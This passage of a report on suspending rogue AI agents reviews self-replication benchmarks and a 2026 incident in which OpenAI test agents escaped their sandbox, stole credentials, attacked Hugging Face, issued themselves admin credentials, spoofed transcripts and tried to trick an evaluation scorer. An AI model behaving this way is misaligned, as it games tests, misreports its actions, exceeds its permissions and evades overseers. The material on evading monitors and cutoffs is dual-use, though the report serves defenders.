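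The study also tested whether copies can copy themselves in turn. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of first-round runs. Copies from successful runs then attacked a new server, succeeding in 9% of runs in the second round and 6% in the third. Each round used different targets, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies were less capable than the original.

These rates give a rough idea of how quickly somebody would have to act. At a 9% success rate, a copy has to make about 11 attempts before it loses its machine to produce one replacement on average. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long, 11 attempts need roughly 6 to 11 hours, and a population of such copies would shrink if owners usually shut them down sooner than that. The study cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, one or two attempts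 would be enough, so shutting machines down within hours would not stop the population from growing unless vulnerable servers were hard to find.

### Tests in which something removes the copies

The nearest thing to a test of suspension comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. They told it to keep the service available and warned it that the number of running copies might fall. An automated process then kept removing copies. The agent succeeded only if it moved the service into a new deployment that the process wasn't cutting back.

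The agent never managed this in 14 of 21 model configurations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs, but in only 40% when it used extended reasoning. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each configuration probably had ten runs, and a gap between seven successes and four could easily be due to chance.

The agents usually noticed the problem but often responded by starting more copies in the deployment that was already losing them, which is like renting more servers through an account that the provider is about to close. A Mistral model started new copies in every run and never moved to safety. A test that only counted new copies would have given that model a perfect score, although its service would not have survived.

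The process that removed copies didn't look for the agent's new deployment, so it was easier to evade than a cloud company, which can close an account and search for others with the same payment card. The agent also had permission to use the rest of the cluster, so it didn't need a new supplier, a payment or an identity. But most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might move much more reliably.

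In its Frontier Risk Report, METR considered whether AI agents could withstand a determined effort by their own company to shut them down, and judged that they could not. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark in which models work through typed commands, has separate levels for replication and persistence. This distinction is useful because starting a copy and keeping it running are different skills.

| Test | Getting a service once | Keeping it | Replacing it after suspension |
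|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | A few tasks; researchers supplied most accounts | One task, restarting the agent after a reboot | Not tested |
| RepliBench | Yes, mostly from simulated companies | Yes, without a provider that tries to end access | Not tested |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Machines taken over rather than rented | Not tested | Not tested |
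| Liu and colleagues | Not tested; the agent already had access | Yes, while a process removes copies | Only by moving within the same cluster |

### What a test against suspension would measure

None of these tests includes a provider that finds an AI's account, closes it and then looks for the next one. They therefore don't measure how long an AI takes to resume operating after a service is suspended, which is the most important quantity for defenders.

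Researchers could measure how long an AI agent takes to recover from a suspension by giving it working accounts with several simulated suppliers, letting it run for a few days, and then suspending one service without warning. They would have to time the recovery separately for each service, because losing each one leaves the AI in a different position.

| Suspended service | What the AI still has | When operation is restored |
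|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | Any copies elsewhere, and its money and identities | The model runs at its former speed |
| API access | The agent program, without a model | The program completes tasks with another account or model |
| Payments | Everything, until a bill falls due | A provider accepts a new payment |
| Identity verification | Its servers, until a provider acts on the failed check | A provider accepts a new identity |
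| Hosting and network access | A running program that may be unable to communicate | The connections it needs work again |

The clock should run until the AI is working again, which may be hours after it has an account, as it was for Railway.

If a suspended server held the AI's only running copy, the AI would stay down unless it had arranged an automatic restart elsewhere or a human helper restarted it. The test result would therefore depend heavily on how many copies the researchers allowed at the start and how much the AI could prepare.

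An average recovery time would be misleading because it would leave out the agents that never recover, just as the 19-hour median for seized booters leaves out those that never returned. It would be better to report the share of agents working again after an hour, a day and a week.

Recovery times would also show whether providers should put more effort into finding accounts quickly or into making them hard to replace. Suppose an AI has one account at a time and a helper to restart it. If an account lasts L days on average and takes R days to replace, the AI runs for L/(L + R) of the time. If accounts last five days and take two hours to replace, it runs about 98% of the time. Finding the accounts twice as fast would reduce that only to 97%, while making replacement take five days would reduce it to 50%. When accounts are this easy to replace, stricter checks on new customers could reduce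 the AI's running time far more than faster suspension.

A good test would require several suspensions, because the agent and the providers could both learn from each one. Researchers could run the series twice, once with providers that treat every account as unrelated and once with providers that search for shared cards or identities. The difference in recovery times would measure how much such searches help. Researchers would also need a comparison group of agents that nobody suspends, because agents break down on their own.

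Realistic tests are harder to run, because testing an agent against real companies without their consent would mean defrauding them. Uuk and colleagues think that responsible research may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities in fully realistic conditions. A cloud company could get closer by having its own fraud staff try to stop an agent inside an isolated copy of its sign-up and billing systems. The copy would have to be well isolated, since agents escaped from several test environments in 2026. The test would also show how long the staff take to find and close an account, which the company might prefer to keep private because criminals could use the information.

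## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents used outside services

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used several companies' services along the way, which made the incident an unplanned test of suspension. OpenAI and Hugging Face later published detailed timelines that show who noticed the agents and how long each company took to cut them off.

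The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

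### What the agents relied on

OpenAI was the agents' most important supplier. They ran on its machines and depended on models it served, so it could have stopped all of them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got everything else from outside companies or those companies' customers.

| Service | Whose it was | What the agents used it for | Who ended the use |
|---|---|---|---|
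| Models and compute | OpenAI | Everything | OpenAI, from 19 July |
| Accounts and servers at Hugging Face | Hugging Face and its users | Data, further credentials and passing instructions | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
| Storage account at "Organization 1", a company OpenAI doesn't name | One of its users | Keeping files and credentials | Agents stopped using it on 13 July; OpenAI later arranged the removal of public files |
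| Application hosted by the cloud company Modal | A Modal customer | Relaying requests and running small programs | No suspension on record |
| Public web tools | Various companies | Passing requests and results | No suspension on record |

The agents used an existing storage account. They found its login details in a public archive on 9 July at 18:14 (all July times are UTC) and uploaded their first files 45 minutes later. The next morning they found 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. As with other stolen accounts, identity checks on new customers would not have helped, and the owners would have had to notice the leak before they could revoke access.

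Agents had also used stolen Hugging Face tokens in May to set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. They set up a second one under a different account 19 minutes later, although nobody had suspended the first account. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July break-in, but the episode shows how quickly an agent can get a spare account if it can find enough credentials.

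The web tools included a screenshot service and sites for sharing text. Many companies offer such tools, so they form a layer with many suppliers in the probability model, and closing one would have achieved little. The number of services the agents misused is less certain. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four besides Hugging Face, while OpenAI's later report details only two, the storage account and the Modal application.

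### A cutoff that lasted two days

OpenAI had cut the agents off once before the break-in. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen the message board and some unauthorised internet access a month before the alert.

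The agents then overloaded the store, and it failed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

The agents had therefore regained access about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and within about a day of the restart. None of the benchmarks measured recovery time, and this is the closest figure on record. It is a poor guide to how fast an AI could find a new supplier, because OpenAI itself restored the service, with flaws it hadn't found. OpenAI had treated the July outage mainly as a software fault. Its incident leaders didn't realise at the time that the agents were coordinating, so they repaired the store and let the evaluations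 continue.

### From the break-in to the last copy

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents first upload files to the Organization 1 account |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal information from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents attacked it |
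| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | By this date, staff report that the research model's whole family is shut down |
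| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another copy from the same family |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, partly by using AI models to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The agents took their last action after the company's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

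By then the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for about 46 hours. They had gone from one server to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so Hugging Face was more than a day too late to prevent that. The break-in started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face might have been faster on a working day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on "any day of the week".

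Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on Hugging Face's own machines. Providers that automatically refuse service to anything resembling a rogue AI could similarly hinder the people trying to stop one.

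### How the two companies found the connection

On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. It could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't tell whom to ask to switch off the model.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in its own research systems, and at first nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. Investigators then examined a file that the agents had left publicly accessible at Organization 1 and used it to find the storage account. The files in that account included credentials for Hugging Face.

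OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have these credentials revoked, but Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package store during its investigation.

The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents were picking up logins that anybody could find and an unrelated thief could have used the same ones. The same was true of the shared storage account, whose login details were also public. But an unrelated thief would have had no obvious reason to leave the name of OpenAI's internal store in Hugging Face's records, so the three matches together made a strong case.

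The two companies had been in contact on 17 July without linking the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and had not yet found the storage account. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's network name in its records. Attribution came a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, and took only a day once OpenAI was looking at its own systems.

The storage account supports the argument for watching an account before closing it, or at least for keeping its contents. If Organization 1 had deleted the account on 10 July, the agents would probably have moved their files elsewhere, and OpenAI would have lost the evidence that led it to Hugging Face. An ordinary suspension needn't destroy that evidence, because cloud companies usually keep a suspended customer's data for weeks.

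### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face was the only outside company known to have cut the agents off before OpenAI contacted it, and it was also the company under attack. OpenAI mentions no suspension by Organization 1 or Modal in its account of the response. The agents used the storage account for four days and the Modal application for more than three and a half days. Modal's platform was secure, and the agents had taken over only one customer's application, so Modal may have had little to notice.

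This record may understate how often outside companies stopped the agents. The agents also made various unsuccessful attempts to break into systems, and ordinary security measures presumably blocked some of them. A company that blocks a strange request rarely finds out that an AI agent sent it.

Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face didn't stop the evaluations at OpenAI, which were still running six days later. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account about eight hours after it was created. They removed 22 such accounts in all and disabled 311 sections of the package store that the agents had used for messages.

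Closing these accounts one at a time wouldn't have been enough. In a separate run on 19 July, agents from a related model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. They could issue another whenever they lost one, so OpenAI had to remove the key and rebuild the systems around it.

OpenAI also had trouble finding all the running copies of the research model. Staff had reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, and OpenAI says it ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another copy, an additional checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that had been handling little traffic. OpenAI owned or controlled the machines and knew which models it was looking for, yet it took ten days from the alert to find the last known copy. Defenders would probably take longer if they had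 to search for a copy with little traffic among other companies' customers.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI says that after the July incident it immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also set up round-the-clock alerts, and teams that receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

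On Sunday 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was still in training found a gap in its network restrictions during a research run and sent a question to a public chatbot. It had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tools hadn't helped. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), citing OpenAI's report, says the chatbot's first answer arrived at 9:50, an alert followed 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, ending it at 12:34.

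The run continued for 164 minutes after the first outside answer. Detection took 12 minutes, and the reviewer saw the alert three minutes later. Deciding what to do and stopping the run took the remaining 149 minutes, about 91% of the total. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 if they still had doubts.

OpenAI had agreed in advance on when to stop, but the automatic system failed, which seems to have undermined the agreement. Staff apparently thought the run might be allowed to continue because it was still going. A cloud company with automatic suspension could make the same mistake and assume that an account is harmless because the system hasn't suspended it.

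The chatbot's operator was poorly placed to notice the agent. The agent asked for the capital of France to test the connection, then sent 18 more questions, and 19 questions would hardly stand out in a public chatbot's traffic. OpenAI, however, could see that a model was using the internet without permission.

### OpenAI's later stop system

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the September incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops a model within 35 seconds.

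Another AI model that monitors the training run can order a job to stop. If such a monitor had raised the alarm on 20 September and ordered the stop itself, and Control Room had worked as described, the run would have ended about 13 minutes after the first outside answer. Almost all of the time saved would have come from removing the 149 minutes of human deliberation and manual work. OpenAI hopes to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would have made very little difference in September.

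Automatic orders will also stop some harmless runs. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. A false alarm in a research cluster does far less harm than Google's mistaken suspension of Railway did, so OpenAI can let a monitor stop runs on much weaker evidence than a cloud company would want before closing a customer's account.

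Control Room may be most useful as a register of what is running. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. OpenAI also keeps checking for models started outside the system. A complete register might have revealed the leftover copy of July much sooner. Raj explains that OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that serves the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. Cloud companies can similarly stop a rented server without knowing anything about the program on it.

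### Who noticed the other incidents

Developers have often discovered such incidents long afterwards, from their own records. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its model Claude had hacked real companies. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency responsible for it. OpenAI also identified 53 cases in which users' images had ended up on outside image-hosting sites.

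Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the affected organisations noticed anything, but in each case the developer had a record of its agents' actions that it could search later. If a rogue AI ran on rented servers, its developer would no longer be recording its actions, and other companies would have to recognise it from the small part of its activity that each could see. Hugging Face did so in July, but the agents there were taking thousands of actions against its own servers. A rogue AI that behaved like an ordinary customer, storing files and paying its bills, would be much harder to notice.

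### Agents that did not need to pay or survive

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2026 of an agent paying for its own hosting. The agents in the July incident did not need to, because OpenAI supplied the expensive processors and the other services were free or belonged to someone else. The servers they took over ran small programs for them, while the models stayed at OpenAI. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can get storage and network access without money or identity documents, but almost no evidence of whether they could get enough computing power to run a frontier model.

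The agents weren't trying to survive either. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. Hugging Face inferred this mostly from the traces the agents left, and thought they were looking for the solutions. METR and Redwood Research, which had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. They found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In both explanations, the agents wanted a better test score, which would be worth nothing to an agent that had left the test.

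An AI that wanted to keep running would probably have behaved differently. These agents altered records to fool the scorer, but they also left files in a public account and attacked a company that was likely to notice. A more careful AI might have stored a few files, avoided Hugging Face's servers and looked for somewhere to run a copy of its model. But it would have had to do this without the help of hundreds of other agents, unless it could find computing power for them too.

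OpenAI ended the July runs by stopping its own evaluations, and didn't need permission or help from any other company. If the agents had been running a model on servers rented elsewhere, the same discovery on Sunday 19 July would have given OpenAI only a storage account, some stolen credentials and the names of a few companies to ask for help.

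## Sharing warnings so that providers cut off service together

A developer that finds its model running on rented servers has to ask other companies to stop it, and the result depends heavily on whether they act together. Suppose a rogue AI runs on one server at a time and, after each suspension, needs 24 hours and a human helper to move to a new host. If providers close its accounts 48 hours apart, it is down half the time but survives as long as new hosts accept it. If all the providers refuse it at once, it stays down until it finds a supplier outside the group.

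This is a simultaneous cutoff, in which several providers suspend service so close together that the user can't move between them. In this example, the other providers have 24 hours after the first suspension to learn what to refuse. A cutoff is harder if the AI keeps a spare copy running at a second company. Suspensions 48 hours apart would then never shut the AI down, because it could open a new spare within 24 hours of each loss. Providers would have to close both accounts less than 24 hours apart.

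The group also has to include nearly every supplier. If an AI tries 20 hosts in random order, one a day, it needs 10.5 days on average to find the only one outside the group. If five are outside, it needs 3.5 days on average. It loses much less time if it applies to all 20 at once. Kiwi Farms' suppliers left one after another over seven weeks, which gave its owner far more time than that to find replacements.

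### The Conficker Working Group

The closest case of worldwide technical coordination is the campaign against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that appeared in November 2008 and built a botnet of millions of Windows machines. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by the Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the campaign and draws lessons from interviews with 15 of its members.

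Every day the infected computers generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. Conficker's author could update the botnet by registering just one of the names. But researchers soon worked out how the program generated its lists, so they could calculate future lists and register the names first. The security company FireEye had tried this against Srizbi, one of the botnets that lost their control servers when McColo went offline. It succeeded for about two weeks but couldn't afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

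Conficker's opponents avoided this problem by getting help from the suppliers. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, waived its fees. The companies Verisign, Neustar and Afilias managed the five domain endings that Conficker's first version used, including .com and .org. China's registry joined more readily than the group had expected. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February 2009, its members had already registered every name on Conficker's lists for the next ten days.

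Four days later, a new version appeared that could receive updates without using the listed names. Another followed in late February, set to generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to organise the national registries. Most agreed to help, though a few said that their countries' rules forbade it, and some wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned.

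The group blocked all the names on 1 April, and nothing happened. About a week later, the infected computers began installing a program that tried to sell fake antivirus software. They had received it through direct connections to one another, which the registries couldn't block.

The group had also made mistakes in March, when it failed to register two or three names, and nearly a million computers upgraded to the more dangerous version. At 250 names a day, the group had about 8,500 names to block between the announcement and the last known mistake on 17 March, so blocking more than 99.9% of them was not enough. The longer lists were harder to block, but each missed name mattered less because a computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it chose at random, it had about a 1% chance of trying any one missed name that day.

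Nearly everyone interviewed for the study thought the group had kept the botnet from its author, but they were judging their own work and also reviewed the study's draft. The author may have had other reasons for doing so little, such as fear of the attention. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, but nobody publicly identified the author. Still, the botnet could have launched a major attack and never did, so the group may well have prevented serious harm.

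The group failed to clean the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, its first two versions were still on an estimated five to thirteen million machines. Nearly a million remained infected about six years after the group took over the domain names.

A rogue AI would be harder to block in one respect, because nobody can calculate which hosting company it will try next. A cloud company would also risk refusing an innocent customer, whereas the registries were mostly refusing names that nobody else wanted. But a successful cutoff would achieve more against an AI. Closing its server account can stop the copy running there, whereas the infected machines belonged to ordinary people and kept running without instructions.

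The group's members most often said that they should have prepared for a longer effort. Many were volunteers with full-time jobs, and some burned out. They suggested hiring a few permanent staff, at most five. One member thought the group would have had "no chance" of stopping two such threats at once. ICANN had never before tried to contact all the national registries in an emergency, and afterwards it began to identify a security contact at each one. Cloud and payment companies could identify security contacts at each other's firms before they have a rogue AI to stop.

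### Existing channels

Companies already warn one another about bad customers and dangerous material, mostly within a single industry. When an acquiring bank closes a shop's account for a reason such as fraud, it has to add the shop to MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants. Other acquiring banks check the list before they take on a new shop. They may accept a listed shop, but most are reluctant to. The list could stop an AI that sells things by card from moving between banks, but it would never include an AI that only buys server time.

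Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. They have to register with the Treasury first, and the law then protects them from being sued for sharing. This would cover sharing information about an AI that laundered the proceeds of fraud, even if the banks thought their customer was human. But cloud companies and AI developers generally can't take part.

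The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, shares hashes of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Members can check uploads against the shared hashes automatically, without sending one another the files, and each decides under its own rules what to remove.

AI companies made a newer arrangement in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, weaknesses in those models, and dangerous capabilities. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud services in the West, so a warning to the Forum's members would reach companies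 that rent out a lot of computing power.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and details of security flaws. Their information-sharing agreement also covers information about possible attackers and about models' ability to act autonomously. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers.

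| Channel | What members share | Who can join | Speed | Does a warning require action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Names and details of terminated merchants and their owners | Acquiring banks | Listing within five days of termination | Banks must check the list but can still accept the merchant |
| Section 314(b) | Suspicions about customers and transactions | Registered US financial institutions | No fixed deadline | No |
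| Terrorism hash-sharing | Hashes of images, videos and other material | Technology companies that meet the membership rules | Automatic checks are possible | No, each member applies its own rules |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats, model weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | The six member companies | No published figure | No |

None of these channels would by itself make providers cut off service at the same time. MATCH comes closest to triggering action, but an AI that moved within 24 hours could be running at a new host four days before the listing was due. Hash-sharing is technically fast, because each recipient can check a warning against its own files instead of trusting the sender's judgement.

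The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which its agreement covers, from incident response, which means containing an incident in real time. Members could presumably call one another during an emergency, but they have not announced a joint procedure for closing accounts.

Public disclosure is much slower. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on 59 incidents that the company Manifold Security collected, in which AI agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version. Companies may have warned the victims privately much sooner. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment, for which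 the AI community had no clear standard.

### What a warning about a rogue AI could contain

A useful warning has to help another company recognise the AI after it has moved. Some clues are precise but easy for the AI to change, while others would probably persist but are harder for a provider to see.

| Clue | Who is likely to have it | Would it survive a move? |
|---|---|---|
| Account links, such as a shared identity, email address or phone | Cloud companies and identity-check firms | Only if the AI reuses them |
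| Payment details, such as a card or wallet address | Cloud companies, card issuers and exchanges | Until the AI finds another source of money; transfers may link old and new wallets |
| Network address of its server | The host and anyone it contacts | Usually not |
| Addresses it regularly contacts | The host or network operator | Yes, if it still uses the same outside services |
| Behavioural traces, such as how it sets up a server | The host, or companies it deals with | Probably, because the same model is making the decisions |
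| Hash of the weights | The developer | Yes, if the file stays exactly the same |
| Statistical fingerprint of the model's answers | The developer | Probably, unless further training changes the model |

The hash of the weights seems the most promising clue, since the developer could share it without sharing the model. But an ordinary hash changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so the AI might change it just by compressing its weights to save memory, even if it wasn't trying to hide. A statistical fingerprint, based on how the model answers a set of test questions, could survive compression. However, a provider would need to see the model's answers to use the fingerprint and the customer's files to check the hash, and cloud companies normally avoid looking at either.

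Behavioural traces may not reliably identify a rogue agent. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), argues that agent failures often leave "no signature to match". Honest agents can also behave much like a rogue one, so a behavioural match is a better reason to investigate an account than to close it.

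Several weak clues can be convincing together, like the matching credentials and other traces that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. A warning limited to clues that one company already considered conclusive would not have revealed that connection.

### Antitrust and privacy

Competing companies take a legal risk if they jointly refuse a customer, because the refusal can look like a boycott. Members of the Conficker group worried that antitrust law might apply to their work. Companies usually deal with this by sharing evidence and then each deciding alone whether to act. This reduces the legal risk, but some companies will decide late or not at all, which gives the AI time to move.

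In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they share signs of cyberattacks with one another or the government. The law includes an antitrust exemption and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026). *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures with companies under the law in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017.

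The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ends |
| Late 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another brief lapse, Congress extends it to 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress passes a further extension, to 11 December |

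Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the law's first lapse had little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the law, so a permanent expiry could have a larger effect. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

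Even a permanent extension would leave a gap, because the law protects only the sharing of information about cyber threats. An AI that broke into a server would clearly count as a cyber threat, but one that rented a server under a false name, paid its bills and attacked nobody might not. A company's lawyers might take longer to decide whether it does than the AI needs to move elsewhere.

Privacy law also limits what companies can tell one another about customers. The Conficker group kept its data about infected computers at Georgia Tech, which members regarded as neutral, and controlled who could see it. Payment companies could similarly let others check whether a card was on a list without publishing the list. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect card numbers well, because a computer can hash every possible number until one matches. The companies would need a secret key or a trusted intermediary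 to do the matching.

### Customers listed by mistake

A shared warning makes a provider's mistake more harmful to the customer. If AWS had automatically copied Google's mistaken suspension of Railway, Railway's programs at AWS would have stopped too.

The rule for suspending uncertain accounts, p > C/(C + H), can account for the greater harm of a mistaken joint cutoff. Suppose that leaving the AI running during an investigation would do 100 times as much harm as one mistaken suspension. A company acting alone should then suspend an account if the chance that it belongs to the AI is above about 1%. If ten companies act on the warning and a mistake harms the customer ten times as much, the threshold rises to about 9%. It would rise less if a joint cutoff also prevented more harm than a suspension by one company.

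A mistake on MATCH can last a long time, because a shop normally stays on the list for five years and generally only the bank that added it can have it removed. The shop's owner may learn of the listing only when another bank rejects an application. By contrast, the Conficker group wrongly took down very few legitimate websites and restored them promptly after their owners complained. Mistakes about new cloud customers might be harder to correct, because these customers might have little history to show, whereas a website's owner can easily prove that the site is real.

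Safeguards could borrow from both cases. A warning could expire after a few days unless the sender supplied more evidence, and the sender could have staff available at any hour to correct it. Recipients could stop the customer's servers without deleting its data, and require supporting evidence from their own records before acting. This requirement would prevent many mistakes, but an AI would keep its service at any company whose records held no such evidence. For a very dangerous AI, companies might sensibly accept weaker evidence and promise quick appeals and compensation instead.

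### When the AI can read or falsify warnings

By late March 2009 the Conficker group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. They had no proof, but the author had adapted quickly to the group's public plans. The group split into smaller teams, partly because the list had become unwieldy, and vetted each team's members again. This made leaks less likely, but the teams communicated poorly with one another.

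A rogue AI could join a warning-sharing list through a stolen employee account. If a company used AI agents to process warnings, an agent that was a copy of the same model might also alert the rogue AI. Even without any access, the rogue AI could check for a warning by applying for an account it didn't need and seeing whether the provider rejected the application. A provider could make this test less informative by delaying its answers or giving the same vague reason for every refusal.

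False warnings could be as damaging as leaks. An AI might report innocent customers until providers stopped trusting the channel, or report the companies that were looking for it. The evidence behind a warning may also be unreliable. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that some of the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation had worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. A warning based only on a model's account of its actions could therefore be false even if an honest employee sent it.

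Digital signatures would show which company's system had sent a warning, but an AI that controlled the system could sign warnings too. Confirming a warning by telephone with a known person would be safer but would take a few minutes. The best protection is probably evidence that recipients can check for themselves, such as a card number in their own billing records. A false report about a card would still hurt its real owner, but it couldn't make providers suspend thousands of unrelated accounts.

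Secrecy also conflicts with the need to include nearly every supplier. A member of the Conficker group told The Rendon Group that "at some point you have to give information to those you don't trust". Providers could reduce the conflict by sending small hosts only the clues they need to recognise an account, and sharing the plan and timing of the cutoff with only a few large companies.

### Joining cloud, payment and AI companies

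There appears to be no channel for cloud, payment and AI companies to work together to close a rogue AI's accounts. The Frontier Model Forum includes AI developers and large cloud companies, but no card network or bank. Section 314(b) and MATCH cover sharing among financial companies. Anthropic has shared technical details about fraudulent accounts with other AI companies and cloud providers, so such exchanges are possible without a formal body for all three industries.

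Gold Eagle, a government programme the White House launched in July 2026, has a broader membership. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, security companies, utilities and banks will use it to coordinate their defences. But the programme is meant for finding and fixing software flaws, and it has no stated role in suspending customers. It is also voluntary. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that at launch the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

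Gold Eagle might later carry warnings about rogue AIs, because many of the right companies would already have contacts there. But those companies may be cautious about what they tell it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Industry groups also say the programme depends on the information-sharing law (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The law's short renewals therefore make Gold Eagle less dependable too.

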